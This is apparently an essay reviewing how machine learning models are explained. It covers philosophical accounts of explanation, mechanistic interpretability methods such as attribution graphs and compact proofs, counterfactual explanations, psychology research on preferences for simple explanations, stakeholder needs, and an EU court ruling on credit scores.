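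In all three accounts, somebody's interests determine what needs explaining. For Craver and Kaplan, the inquirer chooses which contrast to explain. Batterman and Rice seek to explain a pattern of large-scale behaviour. Strevens treats explanations as facts in the world, separate from the communication of those facts, but even he writes that causal claims concern "the high level events that matter to us humans".

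After choosing what to explain, the inquirer has much less freedom. A biologist who decides to explain the shape of a nerve pulse can't also decide whether the timing of the channels affects that shape. Similarly, an inquirer's interest in the bystander doesn't make the bystander's pull a cause of the jar breaking.

Interests also affect an explanation later, in less obvious ways. Strevens's frameworks let scientists decide which parts to presuppose, and he doesn't specify how to balance generality against accuracy, which leaves room for judgement. Craver lets scientists shorten an already complete explanation for practical reasons. Scientists could say when they have made such choices, so that readers know which omissions follow from the facts and which from the scientist's choice.

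### Evidence that links a model to the world

A scientist can also use a machine learning model to explain something outside it, such as a disease. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, is mainly what limits understanding. She disagrees with the many philosophers who would expect an opaque network to be worse at explaining the phenomenon than a simple model.

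She starts with a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although the rule never requires more than 30% of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind.

It makes no difference whether the coins are on a checkerboard or in a computer, or which coin moves first. A person who knew every move would understand segregation no better. Schelling's model at first showed only how segregation *could* arise, because there was no evidence that such preferences cause segregation in real cities. Researchers found limited evidence for this link many years later, and Sullivan holds that the model then began to explain actual segregation, although the model itself had not changed.

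She compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque:

- *Deep Patient* predicts illnesses from medical records. Researchers trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 conditions on 76,214 of them. It predicted schizophrenia well but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests did not help to distinguish patients. The network may therefore partly track doctors' decisions to order tests, which leaves considerable doubt about the link to disease.
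- A second network identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Dermatologists already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the link is strong. The network can help explain why a doctor should take a biopsy of a particular mole, though it is unreliable on darker skin because its training images mostly showed white skin.
- The third network guesses sexual orientation from faces. When shown five photographs of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women at telling which of two people identified as gay. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But they noted themselves that the network used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

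The three networks are equally opaque but differ greatly in what scientists can learn from them, so Sullivan concludes that opacity does not account for the difference. But she grants that a scientist who knows only the inputs and outputs can explain very little, and that answering a question about how the model itself works requires details of its workings.

Sullivan's argument shows that scientists don't need a fully transparent model, but she understates how often the evidence for a link comes from examining the model. To learn that a network relies on grooming, someone has to find out which features it uses. She recommends images that highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's output, and she mentions the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. If the highlights mark the wrong features, they also give bad evidence about the link.

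Her idea also applies to surrogates. When a developer uses a short formula to explain a network, the network is the phenomenon. The developer needs evidence that the formula describes the network, and the formula's simplicity isn't such evidence, any more than the simplicity of Schelling's checkerboard is evidence that it describes Chicago. A score for how well the formula's outputs match the network's is only one kind of evidence.

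### Choosing the parts of a neural network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for that evidence inside the network. They try to explain its behaviour by identifying its parts and how they interact. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires such an explanation to refer to real entities in the model, trace a causal chain step by step and make predictions that could turn out false.

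These requirements don't determine the *grain* of the description, meaning the size of the parts it names. A part could be a single weight, a pattern of activity across thousands of units or a circuit that performs an entire task. Simplicity doesn't determine the grain either, because different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the number of entities, the length of the description and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The number of entities is the same whether the parts are intricate or trivial.

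Researchers who follow these rules can still disagree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams, one in 2023 and one in 2024, that analysed the same small model and reached apparently valid explanations with contradictory mechanisms.

#### Attribution graphs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published one influential method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues. The method replaces part of a language model with a more readable network made of *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku used 30 million features. Even the paper's best replacement network predicted the same next word as the original model in only about half of cases.

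To explain one answer, the researchers correct the replacement at each step by adding back the difference between the original model's computation and the replacement's. The corrected version always gives the original's answer to that prompt, so its fidelity to outputs is perfect, but some of that fidelity comes from corrections that nobody can interpret. The researchers show these corrections as "error nodes" in an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the active features influence each other and the answer.

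The full graph is too large to read. Removing the less important nodes typically makes it about ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by about a fifth. The researchers then group related features by hand. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, this produces a short chain in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". A more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" also contributes. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

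How much detail the hand grouping should keep depends on the question. One node for Texas is enough to show that the model takes an intermediate step. Someone who wanted to know how the model distinguishes Texas the state from Texas the football team would need to split that node up again. In the California test, the researchers changed a supposed cause inside the model and predicted the effect. A surrogate's fidelity score doesn't provide that kind of evidence.

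In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method copies the original model's *attention*, which determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point, so a graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and ignored another. The replacement network is also a cross-layer transcoder, the type of tool that misdescribed the toy model's steps in the 2026 study.

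#### Proofs of performance

Jason Gross and colleagues took a stricter approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small networks to pick the largest number in a short list, then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network.

The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. For lists of four numbers, each from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. This proof is exact and requires no understanding of how the network works. A shorter proof has to use knowledge of the mechanism. For example, if the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies whatever it attends to, a researcher can check these two steps separately instead of testing every list.

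Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the length of each proof with the model accuracy it guaranteed. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave stronger guarantees. The main difficulty came from small, patternless irregularities in the model's weights. A short proof can't account for each one separately, so it has to allow for the worst case in all of them. These allowances add up, and the guaranteed accuracy can fall well below the model's real accuracy.

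A related proof helped assess the two contradictory explanations. The disputed type of network combines two reorderings of a set of objects into one. With five objects there are 120 reorderings, and so 14,400 pairs to test. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wilson Wu and colleagues, 2024) offered a more complete account of these networks. A proof based on this account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for fewer than half of the networks they trained, and took less time than testing every pair. They could not derive any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. So both earlier explanations had left out something that the networks' performance depended on, and a reader could not have detected this from how plausible they sounded.

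These proofs come close to carrying out Strevens's procedure. The researchers start with a full description of the weights, which entails the network's accuracy, and remove detail as long as the description still entails the accuracy they want to guarantee. The guarantee they choose affects how much detail they must keep. The two-step account may be enough to guarantee 90% accuracy, while a guarantee of 99.9% may depend on the irregular weights. These studies use tiny networks, however. Attribution graphs work on a commercial language model, but they include error nodes instead of a guarantee.

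### Experts as an audience

One could see these researchers as just another audience, with more training and patience than a loan applicant. Their choice of detail supports this view, since they group features to suit their question and remove nodes so that a person can read the graph. The 16.8 million runs contain more detail than any of the shorter proofs, yet experts do not prefer them as an explanation.

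Experts' explanations have to meet a stricter standard of evidence. An expert who says that a network works out "Texas" before "Austin" is expected to intervene on the Texas features and report what happens. The expert should also show how much of the computation the explanation leaves out. The standard is stricter partly because experts have access to the weights and can run such tests, and partly because a doctor or an auditor may rely on a published explanation without any means of checking it.

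This doesn't mean every explanation must include the same evidence. The rejected woman needs only the sentence about her debt, but the lender's engineers can test it before she gets it. They can change only the debt in her application and see whether the network approves her.

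## How do everyday explanations differ from scientific ones?

Philosophers sometimes rank explanations by how much of an event's causal history they cover. A full scientific explanation would trace the whole causal chain and show from general laws why the event had to happen. An everyday explanation is partial and names only one or two causes of a particular event. Mittelstadt and colleagues use this distinction to compare what people want from explanations of AI systems with what researchers give them.

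They conclude that people want everyday explanations. An applicant who asks why a bank refused her wants at most to know how the variables in one model led to one decision, not to learn a law of nature.

Most explanation methods in the field, including LIME, produce approximations, which Mittelstadt and colleagues compare to scientific models such as Newton's physics. Newton's laws, like the ideal gas law, are useful to people who know where they fail. The philosopher Mary Hesse sorted a model's properties into those that scientists know match the real system, those they know don't, and those they are unsure about. A trained engineer can sort the properties of Newton's laws this way, but someone who receives a LIME explanation usually can't do the same for it.

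An approximate model can be more useful than a single explanation to experts who know the model's limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues call it a "do it yourself kit" because experts can put new cases into it and answer many questions themselves. They doubt that it is useful to people who don't know its limits. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, by Sandra Wachter and colleagues, made a similar point in 2017 and added that nobody had yet studied how to convey these limits to laypeople. Both papers argue from how the methods work, so they show that an approximate model could mislead laypeople, but not how often it does.

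### Contrast, selection and conversation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. He defines everyday explanations as accounts of why particular facts occurred, rather than of general relationships. This distinction does not quite match one based on completeness, since an air-crash report can explain one event in hundreds of pages, while "smoking causes lung cancer" states a general relationship in four words.

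Miller reports that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. They are contrastive in van Fraassen's sense, because the person asking has an alternative in mind, even if the question mentions only what happened. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is also a reason to do that.

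A foil can greatly shorten an explanation. Miller imagines a program that identifies small animals in photographs, and gives this simplified table of their features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Without a foil (an alternative to compare against), explaining why the program labelled a photograph "beetle" means listing all the features that make something a beetle. If the question is why it chose "beetle" and not "fly", the only possible answer is the number of eyes, because the two animals match on everything else. If the foil is "spider", four features differ and any of them could be the answer. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, would mention only the six legs. This answer is correct only if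 the program responds to the number of legs, since a program that looked only at wings would give the same label for a different reason.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, developed a method for finding such differences inside a neural network that classifies text. The network converts a text into a long list of numbers, h, and has another list of the same length, w, for each possible label. To score a label, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, written w · h. The network prefers label P to label Q when this difference is positive:

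w_P · h − w_Q · h = (w_P − w_Q) · h

Anything in h that contributes equally to both scores cancels out, so the researchers keep only the part of h in the direction w_P − w_Q.

They tried this on a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Networks trained for this task often rely on a shortcut, answering "implies" when the second sentence repeats words from the first. The researchers removed information about repeated words from cases with that answer. They then compared "implies" with each alternative in turn, measuring how much its share of the pair's combined probability fell. The share fell by 0.433 against "neither" but only 0.006 against "contradicts". Repeated words therefore help explain why the network preferred "implies" to "neither", but not why it preferred "implies" to "contradicts". A single importance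 score would hide this difference. However, the method removes only information that a linear formula can detect, so the network may still have used the repeated words at an earlier stage.

Some philosophers deny that every question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people often ask plain "why" questions out of curiosity and then need an explanation that gives an unbroken causal chain. They think people ask contrastive questions mainly when something unexpected happens. A loan applicant who expected approval but was rejected is in that situation.

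Everyday explanations are also selective. People rarely expect to hear every cause, and they leave out what the listener already takes for granted. Someone explaining a house fire mentions the cigarette but not the oxygen in the air. Methods for explaining models also select causes, often by their numerical weight in the prediction. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that relevance also depends on the person's interests and expectations. Miller reports that cognitive biases influence which causes people select, so human selection is an imperfect guide too. He also concludes that people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless it comes with a cause.

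Finally, everyday explanations are social. The explainer takes account of what the listener believes, and the listener can ask for more, so nobody has to fix the amount of detail in advance. Miller imagines a user asking a program why it labelled an image "spider" instead of "beetle". The program answers that the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it determined this, the program highlights the legs in the image.

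None of these features protects the listener from the kind of persuasion that Freiesleben and König criticise. Miller notes that an explainer who wants to gain someone's trust may prefer a convincing reason to the true one.

### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation is contrastive and selective by design. It explains one decision by identifying a change that would have produced the alternative outcome (the foil). In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000.

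A computer can find such statements by searching for an altered version of the applicant's data. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the formula for the search as follows:

argmin over c, max over λ of [ λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x) ]

Here x is the applicant's real data, c is an altered version of it, and f(c) is the target model's output for c. T is the desired output, such as the score needed for approval. The squared term measures how far f(c) is from T, and d(c, x) measures how far c is from x. The number λ sets the penalty for missing T. Because the formula takes the maximum over λ, that penalty can grow without limit, so the search selects the nearest c whose output is exactly T. In practice, software accepts a small error.

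LIME's formula allows an explanation to be less faithful in exchange for being simpler, but the counterfactual formula does not, because the altered data must produce the desired output. The difficult choice is how to define d.

In an invented loan model, applicants get 0.02 points for every €1,000 of income and 0.1 points for every year in their current job, and they need 0.8 points. Someone with an income of €25,000 and one year in her job has 0.6 points. She could reach 0.8 by earning €10,000 more or by staying two more years. Suppose d adds up the steps needed, and one step is either €10,000 or one year. The extra income is then one step away and the extra time two, so the search recommends more income. If a step of income is €2,500 instead, the extra income is four steps away and the search recommends staying two more years, although both recommendations describe the model exactly.

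The choice of distance d also affects how many features change. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers run much the same search to find *adversarial perturbations*, barely visible changes that make a classifier mislabel an image. Most of those researchers use distances that favour tiny changes to many variables. The result is an exact counterfactual, but a person could learn hardly anything from a list of thousands of slightly altered pixels.

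The formula returns a single point, which may be irrelevant to the person who receives it unless d accounts for her circumstances. The point may also not help her judge whether the decision was justified. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge the relevance problem and recommend giving several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, note that a single decision can have arbitrarily many counterfactuals, and ask what makes one better than another. Giving more counterfactuals makes it more likely that one will be relevant, but also gives the person more to read.

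### Do people prefer simple explanations?

If laypeople prefer simple explanations, this might seem a good reason to leave out detail. Experiments give a more complicated picture.

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured simplicity by the number of causes. She used fictional diseases so that participants could not rely on medical knowledge. An alien named Treda has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease causes only the soreness and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When Lombrozo asked students for the most satisfying explanation and gave no further information, 96% chose the single disease.

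This may have been sensible, because having two diseases is usually less likely than having one. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 participants how common each disease was. In the most extreme version, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 had one of the other diseases and 620 had the other. If those two diseases occur independently, about 504 aliens have both (610 × 620 ÷ 750), roughly ten times as many as have the single disease. More than a third of the participants given these numbers still chose the single disease. Across all eight versions, participants took the numbers into account, but they behaved as if the single disease had started with a fourfold advantage.

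The preference for a simple explanation may also have distorted what people remembered. In a third experiment, 108 participants saw test results for individual aliens, chose an explanation and then estimated how common each disease was. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, people who chose it gave an average estimate of 8%, while people who chose the single disease gave 19%. When it was ten times as likely, the estimates were 10% and 29%, although that difference was not statistically significant by itself. The two groups gave similar estimates when the single disease was a reasonable choice. Lombrozo concludes that people probably overestimated how common the disease was because they had committed to it as their explanation.

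In a final experiment, Lombrozo told some participants directly how many aliens had both diseases. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of the earlier participants who had seen the same odds but had to work out the number themselves. People may therefore use simplicity as a substitute for information about probability. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation* found that simplicity had little or no effect on probability estimates, and suggests that this was because participants were told the joint probability. If readers treat surrogates the same way, they may assume a short explanation is true unless someone tells them how often it is wrong.

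Research on real events, by contrast, has found that people tend to prefer more complex explanations. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) discusses two experiments that Zemla and colleagues published in 2017. In the first, 235 people rated explanations from an internet forum and tended to rate the more complex ones higher. The second used six questions, including why China's population was not falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and people in rural areas. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fine. A third combined the two. Of the 90 participants, 75 gave the combined answers higher ratings on average than the separate ones.

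The two tasks differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Lombrozo's participants had to decide which diseases an alien had, and each additional disease was another claim that could be false. Zemla and colleagues asked people to judge a finished explanation, and each additional cause made the event seem more fully explained. Participants may have assumed that the causes were real, but one explanation cited a fall in China's death rate when the rate had risen slightly.

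*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, also found that the preference for simple explanations depends on the task. It was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as in the alien example. It was modest when people chose between one cause and two that together were enough to produce a single effect. In a third arrangement, people preferred the complex explanation.

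Lim and Oppenheimer suggest that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In their first study, 286 people read about events such as a university's successful year, described with either one detail or three. They then rated how complex a satisfying explanation would need to be on a nine-point scale. The average was 4.95 for the shorter descriptions and 5.59 for the longer ones. In the second study, 201 people wrote their own explanations. They used about 26 words for the simple events and 31 for the complex ones, but did not mention significantly more causes for the complex ones. A fourth study, with 253 people, kept the number of details the same but made some events more complex by mixing good and bad news. People again expected the more complex events to need more complex explanations, rating them about half a point higher.

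The third study gives weaker support. In it, 523 people rated their satisfaction with explanations that others had written. For each additional point of complexity in the explanation, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points for complex events and by 0.24 for simple ones. Satisfaction with explanations of simple events tended to keep rising even when the explanations were too complex for the event, whereas it should have fallen if people wanted a close match. The explanations also differed in other ways, so complexity may not have caused the whole effect.

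None of these experiments involved machine learning models, and it isn't obvious what would count as the event being explained. A network with billions of weights may produce a refusal that seems very simple to the applicant. If people match the detail of an explanation to how complex the event seems to them, the size of the network may not affect how much detail they want.

### Preferring an explanation and learning from it

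These experiments mostly measured what people liked or expected. They did not test whether an explanation helped anyone predict an outcome or make a better decision. In Lombrozo's third experiment, people who chose the simple explanation when it was unlikely had a less accurate picture of the diseases than other participants. Satisfaction is also a poor sign of learning, because people often overestimate how much they understand.

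Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes their claim that most people feel they understand the world with "far greater detail, coherence, and depth" than they really do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
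2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

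Later research suggests that trying to explain something may make people more modest about their knowledge in general, whereas the usual interpretation is that it reveals gaps in their knowledge of that item. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three studies in which people explained one thing and rated their understanding of others. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people said that they knew less about how snow forms. A drop in their ratings may therefore not measure how little they know about zippers.

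Some of the overconfidence may come from the wording of the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. The person wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. People who know how to operate a device may mistake this for knowing how its parts work. Still, knowing how to operate it may be all they need. Similarly, a loan applicant can learn how to get a loan without learning how the bank's network calculates its scores.

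Explanations do not reliably correct overconfidence. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners overestimate what they have learned more often than not, and seem especially prone to this when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the problem will grow as search engines and AI systems make answers easier to get, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

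People may ignore an explanation they dislike, so a developer can use their preferences to decide how to present it. To find out whether the explanation helped, the developer needs to test what people can do with it, for example by asking a question about the mechanism, as Rozenblit and Keil did.

### Do science and everyday life have different standards?

Mittelstadt and colleagues say that people rarely if ever achieve full explanations in practice, although the contrast between full and partial explanations suggests that scientists have a higher standard of completeness. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete, because complete understanding would require knowing every variable and condition in a causal system. Scientists also use contrasts and leave out irrelevant causes, as Craver and Kaplan's account of mechanisms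 and Strevens's broken jar illustrate.

Scientists, like laypeople, may understand things less deeply than they think. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, but notes recent views that scientists may not be so different. He attributes the success of science to the ways scientists learn to use their limited understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have the same illusion as the people in Keil's experiments.

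Scientists more often want to explain a general relationship, while everyday questions are usually about a single event. Scientists also tend to know more about the limits of their models.

It is less clear that the two settings have different standards of evidence. A scientist who explains an experimental result has to prove the explanation, while a friend who explains why he was late does not. But a court also explains particular events to people without scientific training, and it can require strong evidence because a mistake could send an innocent person to prison.

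Suppose a statistician builds credit models for one bank, and another bank refuses her a loan. If she were studying the second bank's model for work, she would want to see a surrogate for it, along with the surrogate's error rates and the range of applicants it covers. As an applicant, she mainly wants to know what to change, even though her knowledge of statistics is the same. If the bank gave her the surrogate, she could work out what to change and judge how far to trust that answer. An applicant without her training would need the bank to do that work.

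## What do different stakeholders need, and what does the law require?

A statistician may need one explanation of a credit model at work and another when she applies for a loan. Researchers usually handle such differences by sorting people into groups, and Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) review several of these schemes in *Explainable AI*. In a typical scheme, developers need to know whether a system works as expected and how to improve it. Professionals who make decisions with it need reasons to trust it. People affected by those decisions need to know whether the system treated them fairly, and regulators need to know that its decisions are fair and safe.

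A list of needs doesn't settle how much error each group can accept, which depends on what they will do with the explanation. For a lender, the answers might look like this:

| Stakeholder | Question | Action | Tolerable error | Harmful error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where does the model go wrong? | Repair or retrain it | A false lead that a quick test will expose | An explanation that hides a fault |
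| Loan officer | Should I rely on this score? | Accept, question or override it | A mistake about applicants unlike this one | A convincing reason for a bad score |
| Applicant | Why did the lender refuse me, and what can I do? | Correct the data, contest the decision or reapply | A gap in the account of how the model treats others | A wrong reason, or advice that won't work |
| Auditor | Does the model treat every group lawfully? | Approve the model or order changes | Small errors spread evenly across groups | Errors concentrated in one group |

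The surrogate that matched 95% of the lender's decisions treated sufficient income as essential. A developer could find its mistakes quickly by comparing it with the network, and a loan officer could rely on it for an applicant who meets all three criteria. But it would mislead the rejected woman with long employment about her debt, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the lender rejects everyone with a low income, when the lender approves 50 of the 400 low-income applicants.

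### Why a job title is a poor guide

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, criticise schemes that sort people by role or on a scale from novice to expert. If "consumers" means everyone who uses a model's output, doctors and patients fall into the same group despite their different medical knowledge. Grouping people by whether they act on the output has the same problem, since doctors decide what to prescribe and patients decide whether to accept it. The scale from novice to expert also leaves out useful experience. Doctors with no training in machine learning have worked with other clinical technology, so they already expect a model to make mistakes and can suggest cases to test it on.

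Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what people know separately from what they want. They distinguish three types of knowledge:

- Formal knowledge comes from studying theories, such as the mathematics behind a network's training.
- Instrumental knowledge comes from using tools, such as software for building models.
- Personal knowledge comes from experience, and includes memories of similar events and the values of a community.

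Each type can concern machine learning, the subject of the data (such as medicine or lending), or the wider social setting. For example, a loan applicant who knows nothing about neural networks may have grown up in a district that banks avoided. If an explanation mentions her postcode, she may notice a problem that the developer missed.

Stakeholders' goals also have several levels, from long-term aims to immediate tasks, and people in different roles share many of them. For example, almost everyone involved may want to know whether a model is biased, including its developers and the people it is used to evaluate.

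In this framework, a person's goal determines which facts about the model to include, while their knowledge determines how much the writer has to spell out. An auditor without technical training may need to see the effect of every feature, just as a developer does, but with each feature described in plain words. A scheme that assumes non-experts want less detail would give that auditor too short a summary.

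### What 18 professionals wanted

Many claims about what stakeholders need are speculation. To gather evidence, Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They included former military personnel, government scientists and consultants, and all but two had experience in more than one role. The interviewers asked how the systems had been explained to them, what they felt they needed to know, and when more knowledge would have helped.

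Only about half of the participants said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had received. One could not recall ever needing to understand an algorithm in detail. Another complained that explanations "always stop short". Five said that the available explanations were either too superficial or too detailed. A participant who sometimes had to explain results to a commander mocked superficial explanations: "it takes into account these variables, and chugga-chugga".

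The participants who didn't want to know how a system worked often wanted other information about it. They asked about the data more often than about the model's inner workings. They wanted to know what the system had learned from, whether those data were biased and whether they matched the situation at hand. Many wanted to change the inputs and watch what happened, see examples of the system near its limits, or talk to the engineers. Some had to understand a system well enough to explain it to others. People in different roles often wanted the same things.

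The figure of one half is imprecise because participants spoke about other people's needs as well as their own. Two said both that they or others did not need the technical details and that they or others sometimes did. The sample was also narrow. All 18 participants had postgraduate degrees, the researchers found them through professional contacts, and none was interviewed as someone whom a model had refused a loan or a benefit. The interviews therefore can't establish how much detail such a person wants. They are evidence against writing one fixed explanation for each role, since the same professional may need no detail for routine work and a great deal when the system behaves strangely.

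### Sibyl and the child welfare screeners

In a county in Colorado, teams of social workers called screeners read reports of possible child abuse and decide which ones to investigate. They spend five to ten minutes on each case. The county was introducing a model that gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 of the county's screeners over a year to design a tool that explains these scores.

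The model was simple by the usual standards, a linear model trained on 461 features with LASSO, which sets many of the weights to zero. When three teams of screeners tried it without explanations, they tended to disregard the score if it contradicted their judgement. One team said it wanted to know how the model had arrived at the score.

Thirteen screeners later tested several displays in a total of 73 case analyses. The case descriptions came from real reports with the names changed, and the rest of the data was synthetic. One display used SHAP to list the factors that raised or lowered each case's risk. Screeners marked it as helpful in 91.8% of the analyses, compared with 16.4% for a display that let them change factors and see the new score. Nobody marked a ranking of the factors' overall importance as helpful.

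Parts of the popular list still confused people, even though the model behind it was simple. One participant objected that the list showed missing birth dates for two parents as substantially lowering the risk. The child's age appeared several times, as a number and as yes-or-no entries for different age bands, so one entry could have a large effect while another had none. Zytek and colleagues concluded that, for users like these, the meaning of the factors may matter more than the simplicity of the model.

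The changes to the display had different effects on fidelity. Replacing "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings" loses no information. Merging the age entries and adding up their contributions preserves the total effect of age but hides how much each entry contributes. Showing only ten factors by default leaves out most of the list, although users can click a button to see the rest.

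None of these changes solves the problem of the missing birth dates. A clearer label would not make them a sensible reason for a low score, and leaving them out of the explanation would hide a possible fault. The developers would have to change the model's inputs to fix that.

The screeners mostly wanted information about the child and showed little interest in the model itself, which makes the explanations easy to misread. Some hoped to learn what could change to reduce a child's risk, but they could not learn this from the explanations because the developers had not trained the model on causal relationships.

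The study gives only modest support for the conclusion about meaning and simplicity. Zytek and colleagues did not compare the simple model with a complex one that used clearer factors. They recorded what screeners found helpful but did not measure whether the screeners made better decisions. Screeners' most common reason for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their intuition, so some of their approval may reflect agreement rather than understanding.

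Screeners rarely found the overall ranking or the what-if display helpful during casework, but they thought the ranking could help in training and that supervisors could use the what-if display to review past decisions.

### Keeping short and long versions consistent

Sibyl shows ten factors and has a button for the rest. This is a simple *layered explanation*, in which short and long versions draw on the same evidence. Hoffman and colleagues describe a more elaborate example, an IBM demonstration with separate displays for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. Each display is more complex than the last, and they move from individual cases to an overview of the data.

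Different versions of an explanation can contradict each other. Suppose the lender uses the 95% surrogate to write letters to applicants but gives its auditor the full rule. The woman with long employment would read that only a higher income could get her a loan, while the auditor would read that lower debt could too.

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) proposes a way to prevent such contradictions. Engineers, decision-makers and the public receive different accounts, but each links its claims to the same records of evidence and assumptions. Each account also identifies its simplifications and directs readers to supporting material or an expert. When the evidence changes, someone reviews all the accounts that depend on it.

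Even when the evidence is stored in one place, someone must be responsible for checking explanations against it. In one hypothetical case, a community uses AI forecasts to choose between energy projects, and the public summary omits uncertainty that the technical version includes. A named person is responsible for comparing both versions with the current forecasts, and for correcting or withdrawing the summary if it misleads. Without that person, the discrepancy could remain indefinitely.

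If the short version comes from a surrogate, Zhu and colleagues also want the developers to define how much the surrogate may disagree with the target model and to disclose where it is unreliable.

A lender could test its letters by checking that everything an applicant can validly conclude from the short version is also true according to the long one. "Had your debt been low, the lender would have approved you" passes this test, but "only a higher income would help" fails.

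Passing does not guarantee that either version is true. If the lender derived both from the surrogate, they would agree with each other and both be wrong about the network. Zhu and colleagues recognise the related danger that a shared account can become the authorised interpretation, and suggest that critics may need independent accounts. They have not tested their design on real users and acknowledge that several versions take more work to maintain than one.

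### The EU Court of Justice on credit scores

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. It argued that trade secrecy protected everything else.

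The Viennese court hearing the case appointed an expert, who thought CK should get much more, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

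The EU Court of Justice set a different standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges reasoned that the right's purpose is to let people effectively give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it.

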